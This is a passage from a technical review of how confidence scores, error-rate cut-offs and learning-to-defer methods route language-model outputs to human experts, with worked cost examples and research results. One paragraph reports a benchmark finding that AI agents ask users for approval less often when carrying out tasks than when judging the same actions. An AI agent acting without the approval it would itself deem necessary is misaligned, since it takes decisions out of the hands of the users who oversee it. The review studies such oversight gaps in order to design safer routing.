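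Calibration can improve while ranking gets worse. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), step-by-step reasoning reduced calibration error by 61% but also lowered AUROC by 23%. The models were right more often, which brought their accuracy closer to their confidence without making confidence a better guide to the remaining errors. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. An organisation can check how often outputs with a score of 0.9 are right and relabel the score to match, but this doesn't change the order in which outputs are ranked.

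Even when confidence scores rank outputs well, only a small share of outputs may score high enough to rely on. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) tested a system on two groups of patients. When the system's confidence was at least 0.95, its top recommendation matched the reference answer 97% of the time in one group and 99% in the other, but only 14% and 18% of cases met that threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 raised those shares to 33% and 40% but reduced the match rates to 94% and 96%.

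### How the signals compare

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence, agreement and the average of the two on 17 tasks, mostly multiple-choice exams. It tests three mid-sized open models that reason before answering: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. The table gives the average AUROC across the models.

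| Tasks | Stated confidence, 1 answer | Stated confidence, 8 answers | Agreement, 8 answers | Both, 2 answers | Both, 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3 tasks) | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Sciences, health and economics (8) | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities, law and business (6) | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |
| Law alone | 0.574 | 0.594 | 0.668 | 0.654 | 0.681 |

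In all three subject groups, combining stated confidence with agreement between two answers worked better than using either signal from eight answers, and took about a quarter of the computation. Among individual subjects, stated confidence worked worst in law, where agreement among eight answers slightly outperformed the combination from two. An organisation that chose its signal by testing on mathematics problems would greatly overestimate how well it works on legal ones.

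Other comparisons rank the signals differently. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) found that agreement worked better than stated confidence on every dataset it tested. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming, with models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. The best method depended on the task, though methods that compare repeated answers did best overall. Stated confidence may be more useful in larger commercial models. In three comparisons in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), it had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and beat semantic entropy each time.

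Errors are harder to predict in long documents. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that a range of signals that need no training, including semantic entropy, ranked long texts from Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 little better than chance. These are older models, but the result suggests that a single score for a whole referral letter may be unreliable.

### Predicting errors in content moderation

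*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) also combines signals to predict errors, in this case in content moderation. A language model judges whether a post breaks a rule and replies with a single digit meaning no, yes, too little evidence, or a rule that doesn't settle the case. A linear regression, trained on decisions with known answers, then estimates the chance that the decision is right. Its inputs are the model's stated confidence, whether the model chose either of the two inconclusive replies, and measures computed from the token probabilities, such as the gap between the two most likely replies. Decisions whose estimate falls below a cut-off go to a person.

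When GPT-4o mini judged English texts, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.836 for the best single signal. The test set had about 900 decisions, 150 of them wrong. The counts in the table follow from the scores and escalation numbers that Bachar and colleagues report.

| Signal used by the router | Decisions sent to people | Wrong decisions among them | Correct decisions among them | Wrong decisions released |
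|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two likeliest replies | 331 | 117 | 214 | 33 |
| Trained error predictor | 148 | 105 | 43 | 45 |

The predictor more than halved the reviewers' work, almost entirely by avoiding false alarms, but the router released 12 more errors. Bachar and colleagues calculate that the cost fell 71%, from $132 to $38. However, their formula adds the cost of every error released and subtracts the cost of every error caught, which counts the caught errors twice. If each error counts once and a review costs 0.64 times as much as an undetected error, the ratio they use, the predictor costs as much as 140 errors, the single signal 245, and releasing everything 150. The predictor is still the cheapest, but it saves only about 7% compared with releasing everything. The saving would be larger if reviews were cheaper or errors costlier.

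On short videos in 12 languages, the AUROC rose from 0.840 to 0.887 for GPT-4o mini but fell from 0.752 to 0.683 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each video test set contained only 45 errors, so small differences between models mean little. Bachar and colleagues also tried having the models reason before replying, but stopped because it inflated confidence and harmed calibration.

### When confident outputs are wrong

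Checking whether a model's answers agree does not detect a mistake the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the model's first, wrong answer. Semantic entropy is then zero, as it would be if the model were reliably right.

Such errors can be common on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed data that students had collected by putting each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, to a model 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its error rate across all cases was 52%, so high agreement was of almost no use for deciding which answers to route to an expert. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached high agreement less often, and was wrong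 in 36% of the cases where it did.

GPT-4.1 is an old model, and some of the questions may have faulty answer keys. But Ding found a similar pattern in newer models in a small check on 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers. Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on another set of 48 questions fell from 50% to 29%.

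Taking more samples only measures more precisely how often a model repeats an error. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that a second model can expose a repeated error by giving a different answer. However, models often share errors. Changing how a model is trained can also help. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, makes it overconfident. They found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, reduced the calibration error of the small model Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879.

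Distribution shift can also change which signal best detects errors. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested a very small model that extracts names from financial text. On familiar text, the probability of the whole output was the best error detector, with an AUROC of 0.839, but this fell to 0.661 on news and 0.626 on tweets. Confidence in the extracted names alone was a better detector on both, at 0.690 on news and 0.721 on tweets. A company that chose its signal by testing on familiar text would therefore have chosen the wrong one for tweets. Agreement among answers also became misleading when it was highest, because the model could be consistently wrong.

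If a shift affects only calibration, experts can label a batch of new cases and the organisation can use those labels to recalibrate the scores. This doesn't work if the scores also no longer separate correct outputs from wrong ones. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), a large change in the difficulty of biomedical questions reduced AUROC to about 0.5, which is chance level. Trained predictors are vulnerable too. In *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), small classifiers that read a language model's internal state sometimes ranked the same new outputs in nearly opposite orders when they had been trained on different datasets.

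### Doubt about facts and disagreement among experts

A low score alone doesn't identify the kind of uncertainty involved. Ou and colleagues distinguish *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a model's limited knowledge and can be reduced with more data or the right document, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is inherent in the task. For example, a pharmacy record can settle a model's uncertainty about whether a patient takes 5 mg or 10 mg of bisoprolol, but there may be no fact to look up when moderators disagree about whether a joke is satire or abuse. Sampling the model a thousand times would measure the spread of its answers precisely but wouldn't resolve the moderators' disagreement.

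Confidence signals can miss such cases. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) found that a model making moderation decisions can be most confident on some of the posts that people disagree about most. A router that relied on the model's confidence could fail to send satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language to reviewers. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) suggests checking whether several AI moderators reach the same conclusion and whether they give similar reasons. The pattern of matching conclusions and reasons identified contested posts better than the amount of disagreement did.

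Agreement with a single human is also a doubtful test of a model on contested material. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with people sorting texts into categories. In the studies where people were most consistent, average agreement between a model and a person was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on texts that divided people. Much of the apparent model error on the divisive texts may come from ambiguity in the texts or the instructions.

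Disagreement among experts doesn't always mean that a question has no answer, however. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) treats disagreement as a direct measure of irreducible ambiguity. But in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), physicians grading AI answers to health questions disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked information or was unclear. They disagreed about as often in cases with real medical ambiguity (13.4%) as in cases with no uncertainty (13.2%). For many disputed cases, then, the best next step may be to ask the patient another question.

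Bachar and colleagues make a similar distinction with two inconclusive replies, one for posts with too little evidence and one for posts that the rules don't settle. They propose sending the first group to senior reviewers and using the second to revise the rules.

### Agents that ask for help

An outside router usually receives an output after the model has finished it. An agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps, can instead stop and ask a person as soon as it lacks something it needs. This could prevent a lot of wasted work if the agent recognises that something is missing.

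Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this on 150 software tasks and 150 database queries. In each task, people removed or obscured three to five pieces of information that an agent could not then look up or guess. For instance, a query might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask questions of another language model, which simulated a human and answered only questions about these gaps.

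The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Queries, full information | Queries, agent must ask | Software, full information | Software, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

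Completion rates understate how well the agents asked about gaps, because missing one gap out of about four was enough to fail a task. On the database queries, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14%. On software, no model asked about more than 37%. All four models now have successors. Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions by rewarding it for relevant ones, and the improvement carried over between the two kinds of task.

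The test also shows why an outside router can't simply take over finding the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of them when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. A router that reads only the request would face the same difficulty. One that reads only the finished query may find a sensible definition of a quick pit stop and be unable to tell that the agent made it up.

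Leaving the decision entirely to the agent risks too few requests for approval. *DelegationBench* (2026) gave models 156 invented scenarios and compared their choices when judging a proposed action with their choices when carrying out the task. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out the task. A developer who tests an agent only by asking it whether an action needs approval will therefore overestimate how often it seeks approval in use. For actions experts already know are risky, such as changing a dose, a fixed rule outside the agent can require approval whether or not the agent asks for it.

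## Setting the cut-off between release and review

A confidence signal ranks outputs, but the organisation still has to choose a cut-off score below which outputs go to an expert. It can set the cut-off by cost, so that experts review an output only when the review saves more than it costs. It can also set the cut-off by error rate, releasing as many outputs as possible while keeping the share of wrong ones below a target.

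### When a review pays for itself

The cost approach goes back to a rule that Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of the rule, in which the classifier should reject a case when the expected loss from answering is at least the cost of rejecting. If a rejection costs a fifth as much as a wrong answer, the classifier should answer only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right.

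Chow's rule puts a single price on rejection, whatever happens to the case afterwards. Expert reviewers miss errors, and the price has to reflect that. Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, *c* the cost of a review, *L* the cost of a released error and *d* the reviewer catch rate. Releasing the output unread costs *pL* on average. Reviewing it costs *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, because some errors get through anyway. The review is cheaper when

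*p* > *c*/(*dL*).

If a review costs $20, an error costs $2,000 and reviewers catch 70% of errors, the cut-off is an error probability of about 1.4%. If reviewers catch only 35%, it rises to about 2.9%. An organisation with weak reviewers should send them fewer cases because each review prevents less harm, although training the reviewers may be a better use of its money.

In the earlier example of 10,000 letters, 1.2% of the letters that the verifier passed were wrong. At these prices it is cheaper to release them unread, because reviewing all 8,650 would cost $173,000 and catch 70 errors that would otherwise cost $140,000. With perfect reviewers the cut-off would be 1%, and reviewing all of them would save money.

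The formula assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct output. If they introduce an equally costly error into a share *s* of correct outputs, the cut-off becomes (*c* + *sL*)/((*d* + *s*)*L*). For example, if reviewers catch 70% of errors but spoil 1% of correct letters, the cut-off rises from 1.4% to 2.8%.

The rule also explains why review saved so little in the content-moderation study by Bachar and colleagues. At the study's prices, even a perfect review saves money only if the decision is more than 64% likely to be wrong. Of the decisions sent to people, 71% were wrong when the trained predictor selected them, but only 35% were wrong when the single signal did.

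The cost of a review also varies. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) argues that a router must count the congestion it causes by adding a case to the experts' queue. If congestion on a busy afternoon doubles the cost of a review to $40, the cut-off doubles too.

### Why severity can outweigh confidence

Errors differ widely in cost, which a single figure for *L* doesn't reflect. Suppose a letter about a skin rash has a 5% chance of containing a minor error that costs $200 to fix. Reviewing it saves 0.7 × 0.05 × $200 = $7 on average, less than the $20 the review costs. A letter about a heart drug has only a 0.05% chance of giving the wrong dose, but a wrong dose costs $100,000, so reviewing that letter saves $35 on average. The router should release the first letter and send the second to an expert, even though the first is a hundred times as likely to be wrong.

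For the heart drug, the cut-off is an error probability of about 0.03%. To show with 95% confidence that a group of letters is that reliable, experts would have to label about 10,000 of them without finding a wrong dose. Few organisations have that many labelled letters about one class of drug, so a fixed rule that sends every letter about that class to an expert is more practical than a very high confidence threshold.

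Averaging over different kinds of error can hide the dangerous ones. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) considers AI agents that fill in the fields of an action, such as a payment. If the organisation sets one error limit for the whole action, many accurate entries in low-stakes fields can offset frequent mistakes in the recipient or the account number. The paper proposes a separate limit for each type of field.

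### Turning labelled cases into a guarantee

Chow assumed that the probabilities are known. A survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), warns that his rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are estimated from data, as a language model's always are. However, the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the cut-off a case falls. An organisation can therefore use the score only to rank outputs, and measure how often outputs above a given score are wrong.

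To set the cut-off, an organisation needs a *calibration set*, a random sample of outputs that experts have labelled right or wrong. Suppose 300 outputs in the set score above some cut-off and 5 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 1.7%, but another sample might have contained two errors, or nine. If the true rate were 3.5%, a sample of 300 would contain five or fewer errors only about 5% of the time. This makes 3.5% the 95% upper bound on the true rate, known as the exact binomial or Clopper–Pearson bound. An organisation with a target of 2% can't rely on this cut-off, even though the observed rate is below 2%.

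Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use this bound to choose the cut-off. The organisation first sets a target error rate and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 5%. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Start with a strict cut-off, and count the outputs in the calibration set that score above it and the errors among them.
2. Compute the exact upper bound on the error rate.
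3. If the bound is within the target, loosen the cut-off slightly and repeat.
4. Stop as soon as the bound exceeds the target, and keep the last cut-off that passed.

The table shows an invented run with a target of 4%.

| Cut-off | Outputs accepted | Errors | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 150 | 1 | 0.7% | 3.1% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 300 | 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% | Pass |
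| 0.90 | 450 | 10 | 2.2% | 3.7% | Pass, and kept |
| 0.85 | 600 | 19 | 3.2% | 4.6% | Fail |

Someone who looked only at observed rates would have chosen 0.85, because 3.2% is below 4%.

Trying many cut-offs and picking the best raises the risk that a bad one will look good by chance. Testing them in a fixed order limits this risk, because the procedure can end on a bad cut-off only if the first bad one it tests passes, and the bound allows that at most 5% of the time. The usual alternative, a Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among all the cut-offs, which makes each test much harder to pass. The fixed-order search has to begin at a cut-off that accepts enough outputs, since ten outputs without an error still have an upper bound of 26% on the error rate.

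### How the procedure performed

Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on language models that judged which of two texts people would prefer, counting any disagreement with the human label as an error. They used three judges in sequence, from the cheapest to the most expensive: Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Each judge had its own confidence cut-off. Cases below the cut-off went to the next judge, and the system abstained if GPT-4 Turbo's confidence was also too low. To keep the overall chance of failure at 10%, the procedure allotted a third of that 10% to each judge.

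The team developed a method called *Simulated Annotators* to calculate the confidence score. The program shows the judge five examples of one person's past choices and records the probability the judge gives each answer. It repeats this with examples from four other people, then uses the average probability of the favoured answer as the confidence score. The score is low if the judge's choice depends on whose examples it is shown.

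On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, this reduced GPT-4 Turbo's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723, compared with using the probability from a single prompt. With random choices in place of the people's choices, the figures were still 0.113 and 0.705. Most of the gain on this dataset therefore seems to come from varying the prompt, while imitating individual people seems to add a little.

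The main experiment used summaries of posts, with 500 labelled cases for calibration and a target of 90% agreement with people. The team repeated it on 1,000 random splits of the data. Coverage here is the share of comparisons that the judges decided.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no abstention | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, untested cut-off of 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
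| GPT-4 Turbo, cut-off chosen by observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges, cut-offs chosen by upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The last two methods had almost the same coverage, but choosing by the observed rate missed the target in more than half of the runs. The judges were models from 2023 and 2024, so the coverage figures are out of date. Trusting the observed rate is still risky with newer models, because the risk comes from the sample size.

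### Newer methods

Later work has mostly tried to raise coverage. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) does so by settling for a weaker guarantee. With a 10% target, its method allows a cut-off if the number of errors is at least one below 10% of the accepted cases, so 300 accepted cases may include 29 errors. The exact bound at 95% confidence would allow 21. SCOPE's guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets an organisation might have drawn, but each organisation has only one, and its own error rate may exceed the target.

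In tests that targeted a 10% error rate, the averages were between 9.7% and 9.9%. With averages so close to the target, many single runs probably exceeded it. Coverage depended on the judge and the task. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, it ranged from 25% with a small Qwen2.5 model to 54% with Llama-3.1-70B. On the easier RewardBench, it ranged from 59% to 98%.

SCOPE also derives a confidence signal by having the judge compare the two answers in both orders and averaging the probabilities, so a judge that merely favours the first answer gets a score near 50%. For Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, this signal had an AUROC of 0.777 with two model calls, against 0.600 for Simulated Annotators with five.

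Badshah, Emami and Sajjad's later paper, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), had small models judge whether answers to factual questions were right. An unsure judge received the top three results of a web search and tried again, abstaining if it did not meet a separate cut-off for the second attempt. On one set of questions with a 20% error target, this raised the coverage of Qwen3-8B from 7% to 82%. However, retrieval made the judge less certain in 14–29% of cases, and at a 5% target no judge covered more than 21% of any dataset. The researchers excluded the remaining cases from evaluation and did not send them to human reviewers.

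Some error targets can't be met without a lot of review, however good the method. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share of outputs a system must withhold as (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*), where *μ* is the share of all outputs that are wrong and *α* is the target error rate for released outputs. A perfect signal would achieve this minimum by removing only wrong outputs until the rest met the target. A 72-billion-parameter model that extracted names from text had an error rate of 24%, so a 10% target required withholding at least 15.6% of its outputs.

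Real signals also withhold correct outputs. In the example of 10,000 letters, the verifier sent 1,350 to experts, but a perfect signal could reach the same error rate among released letters by withholding about 390. An organisation can estimate the minimum number to withhold from a small labelled sample before it pays for a router.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A guarantee of this kind limits the average error rate among released outputs. Chow's rule applies to each output separately, so the two can lead to different decisions. Suppose a system releases 9,000 letters with a 0.5% chance of error and 1,000 with a 9% chance. The average is 1.35%, within a 1.4% target. But if each error costs $2,000 and reviewers catch 70% of errors, reviewing one of the riskier letters costs $20 and saves $126 on average, so the router should have sent all 1,000 to an expert.

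The guarantee is also only as good as the labels in the calibration set, because it bounds disagreement with whoever supplied them. Jung and colleagues give an example in which people compared two answers to a question about the inventor Nikola Tesla. One answer was short and correct, and the other was fuller but called him "she". All the annotators preferred the fuller answer and so did the judge, so the case counts as a success. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the labels in the main experiments came from another small language model, which compared each answer with a reference. When the researchers instead required an exact match with the reference, coverage on one dataset fell from 56% to zero at a 15% target, because the rule marked many correct answers as wrong for their wording.

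Finally, the mathematics holds only if new cases resemble the calibration set, so it no longer applies after a distribution shift. Some shifts do little damage. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on answers from one group of models and tested them on answers from another, and the judges still met the target in more than 90% of runs. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after three months, and error rates stayed within the target although many of the results had changed. They still advise recalibrating after any change to the task, the model or the judge. By that advice, an organisation that changes its model every quarter would need four new calibration sets a year.

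Kotte tested harsher shifts by setting cut-offs on one dataset and applying them to another where the overall error rate was above the target. The error rate among released outputs exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the cut-off after each error didn't bring any of the 14 within the target, although it worked well when conditions changed gradually. A monitor with access to the outcome of every case correctly certified none of the 16.

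*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi, 2026) addresses the related problem of a model that keeps learning while in use. The method re-tests each possible cut-off as results arrive and is designed to keep the error limit valid at every step, whereas many online methods control only the long-run average error. But an organisation that adjusts its cut-offs in use has to keep identifying which released outputs were wrong, usually by auditing a sample.

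### Groups that bear more of the errors

An average can also hide differences between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested image and text classifiers on five datasets. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide how one sentence relates to another, they let the classifier answer only the half of cases it was most confident about. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group of cases and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. The gap between the two grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

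When a classifier was tested on recognising hair colour in photographs, abstaining more often lowered accuracy in the worst group, because its most confident answers there were more likely to be wrong. This can happen when a model relies on a shortcut. For example, a model that looks for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays may learn to recognise the tubes doctors use to drain it. It can then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

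These classifiers are much older than current language models, but any model that makes confident errors about one group can cause the same problem. A shared cut-off can also send some groups to review far more often than others, because, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes, uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups. The choice of signal affects how large this difference is. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) compared two signals at 80% coverage, using models that classified photographs of birds. The difference between the top two scores produced coverage gaps between groups 2.5 to 5.5 times as large as those from the top score alone, but the top score led to more errors overall.

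One remedy is to calibrate a separate cut-off for each group, but this requires many more labels. If one group needs 300 accepted cases for a useful bound, ten groups need 3,000. A random sample would need 15,000 letters to include 300 from a group that accounts for 2% of them, so experts would have to label extra letters from that group. If the organisation wants 95% confidence that all ten limits hold at once, it can allow each only a 0.5% chance of failure, which raises the upper bound for 5 errors in 300 from 3.5% to 4.6%.

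The method still works with fewer labels, but it releases less. Badshah and colleagues tested it on a set of difficult questions with a 15% error target and found coverage of 25% with 200 labelled cases, 41% with 500, 49% with 1,000 and 53% with 1,500. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), which controls errors group by group, uses a minimum group size of 30 and a 10% target. With 30 accepted cases and no errors, the exact bound would be 9.5%, just within that target. A single error would raise it to about 15%.

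Separate cut-offs can hold every group to the same error limit, but they don't release the same share of each group's outputs without review. By Kotte's formula, a 5% target means withholding at least 3% of outputs for a group with an 8% error rate and at least 16% for a group with a 20% error rate. If the experts' queue is slow, the second group faces delays more often, so the organisation should track each group's coverage as well as its errors.

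Jones and colleagues changed the model rather than the cut-off, training classifiers to reach similar accuracy in every group before any abstention. This required knowing each training example's group. When these classifiers abstained on uncertain cases, accuracy improved in every group.

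## Sending each case to the right expert

A cut-off based on the model's chance of error, like those in the previous section, doesn't account for how the expert's accuracy varies between cases. An expert can be less accurate than the model on cases the model often gets wrong, and more accurate on cases it usually gets right. Suppose a system handles two kinds of case, and the expert's answer replaces the model's whenever the router defers. In kind A, the model is right 60% of the time and the expert 55%. In kind B, the model is right 80% of the time and the expert 97%. A router that defers whenever the model's confidence is below 70% sends A to the expert and keeps B, but the system would be more accurate if it did the opposite.

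| Arrangement | Errors in 100 A cases | Errors in 100 B cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Expert decides everything | 45 | 3 | 48 |
| Defer when confidence is below 70% | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Defer when the expert is more accurate | 40 | 3 | 43 |

The confidence cut-off does worse than never deferring. Moving it doesn't solve the problem, because any cut-off high enough to defer B also defers A.

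Models and experts have different strengths in practice. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scarring, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. A program that decided when to rely on the model reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%.

### Training a model to defer

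*Learning to defer* means training a router on past cases to choose between the model and the expert. Each training case needs the right answer and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the model and the router together. They start from a loss that counts the errors of whoever decides each case:

loss = [router keeps the case and the model is wrong] + [router defers the case and the expert is wrong]

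Each bracket equals 1 if its contents are true and 0 otherwise, and the system's loss is the average over all cases. The best possible rule is to defer to the expert when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer.

Training can't minimise this loss directly. It changes a network's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. Most small steps change no decision, so the count of errors stays the same and doesn't indicate which direction would lower it. Mozannar and Sontag therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function used in place of the count.

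Their network has one output for each possible answer and one more for "defer". It turns these outputs into shares *q* that add up to 1, and the system takes the option with the largest share. If *y* is the right answer, the surrogate loss for one training case is

−log *q*(*y*) − [expert was right] × log *q*(defer)

The first term shrinks as the network gives a larger share to the right answer. It applies to every case and is the usual loss for training a classifier. The second term shrinks as the share for "defer" grows, but it applies only when the expert was right, so nothing in the loss favours deferring to an expert who was wrong. When both terms apply, they compete, because the shares for the right answer and for "defer" can't both approach 1.

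Suppose that, over many similar cases, the best answer is right with probability *a* and the expert with probability *e*. The surrogate loss is lowest when the best answer's share is *a*/(1 + *e*) and the share for "defer" is *e*/(1 + *e*), so the larger share goes to whichever is right more often. In case A these shares are 0.39 and 0.35, so the system keeps the case. In case B they are 0.41 and 0.49, so it defers.

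An organisation could instead train the model alone, train a second program to predict when the expert is right, and compare the two confidence scores. This also produces the best rule if data are plentiful and both programs are flexible enough. When data are limited or the programs are less flexible, joint training has an advantage because the model needn't learn the cases that the expert will handle. Mozannar and Sontag tested both methods on small photographs in ten categories, with a simulated expert who knew five of the categories perfectly and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and separate training reached 62.3%.

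They also add a weight, *α*, that reduces the first term when the expert was right. At *α* = 0, the model ignores those cases. In a simulation where the model could draw only straight boundaries between groups, this setting beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average. Settings of 0.5 and 1 only matched separate training, because the model was still trained to fit cases that it was too simple to learn.

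### What consistency guarantees

The surrogate loss is useful only if minimising it also minimises the real loss. Mozannar and Sontag prove that theirs is *Bayes-consistent*, which means that with unlimited data and a model that can represent any rule, minimising it produces the best deferral rule. But organisations have limited data and use a particular family of models, which theorists call *H*.

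Two other guarantees take the family into account. *Realizable H-consistency* means that if some model in the family could, together with the expert, make no errors, minimising the surrogate loss finds such a model. Mozannar and Sontag's loss lacks this property. An *H-consistency bound* covers imperfect training. It limits how far the real loss can be from the family's best, given how far the surrogate loss is from its own best, with an allowance for what the family can't represent.

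*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) describes surrogate losses that have all three properties. The guarantees concern only the training objective, so they don't ensure that training reaches the minimum or that the expert will be as accurate next year as in the training data.

### Several experts with different skills and costs

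Most organisations can send a case to more than one person. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, give the network a separate "defer" output for each expert. Sending a case to an expert has a cost, which can combine a charge for a wrong answer with a fixed fee. The best option is the one with the lowest expected cost.

In this invented example, a referral letter about a heart drug can go out as the model wrote it or go first to a pharmacist or cardiologist. Their fees are fractions of the cost of an ordinary error.

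| Option | Chance of being right | Fee | Expected cost, ordinary error | Expected cost, error ten times as serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 80% | 0 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Pharmacist | 90% | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1.02 |
| Cardiologist | 97% | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

The pharmacist is the best choice for ordinary errors and the cardiologist for serious ones. A router that always chose the most accurate expert would send both letters to the cardiologist.

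The surrogate loss has the same first term as before, plus a term for each expert *j*:

−(1 − *c*) × log *q*(expert *j*)

Here *c* is the cost of using that expert on the case, on a scale from 0 to 1. The term has full weight if the expert was right and the cost was 0, and no weight if the cost was 1. With one expert and zero cost, the formula is the same as Mozannar and Sontag's.

On the ten-category photographs, accuracy rose from 73.3% with one expert to 77.1% with two and 78.7% with three. When each expert also had a fee, the third added only 0.1 percentage points. These experts were neural networks of different sizes, so the experiment didn't test the effects of fatigue or staff turnover. The theoretical bounds loosen as the number of experts grows, so a larger panel may need more training data.

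Many organisations buy their model and can't retrain it. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extend the three guarantees to routers that learn to choose between a fixed model and one other expert. Under extra assumptions, the guarantees also hold for larger panels. For joint training with several experts, they prove realizable H-consistency for a family of losses that excludes the logarithm used above.

### CoDoC: choosing between a diagnostic model and clinicians

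CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is a router for medical images that works with a fixed diagnostic model. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, describe the system, and Nature Medicine published the work in 2023. For each past case CoDoC needs the model's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. It then works in three steps:

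1. It estimates how often the model and the clinicians are right at each score, smoothing over nearby scores because few cases share exactly the same one.
2. It finds the ranges of scores where the clinicians do better, given the weight that the hospital puts on missed disease and on false alarms.
3. It defers new cases whose scores fall in those ranges.

The main test used breast scans from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. Two people normally read each scan there, and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC was trained on a separate set of 60,755 cases. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the system cleared.

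| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
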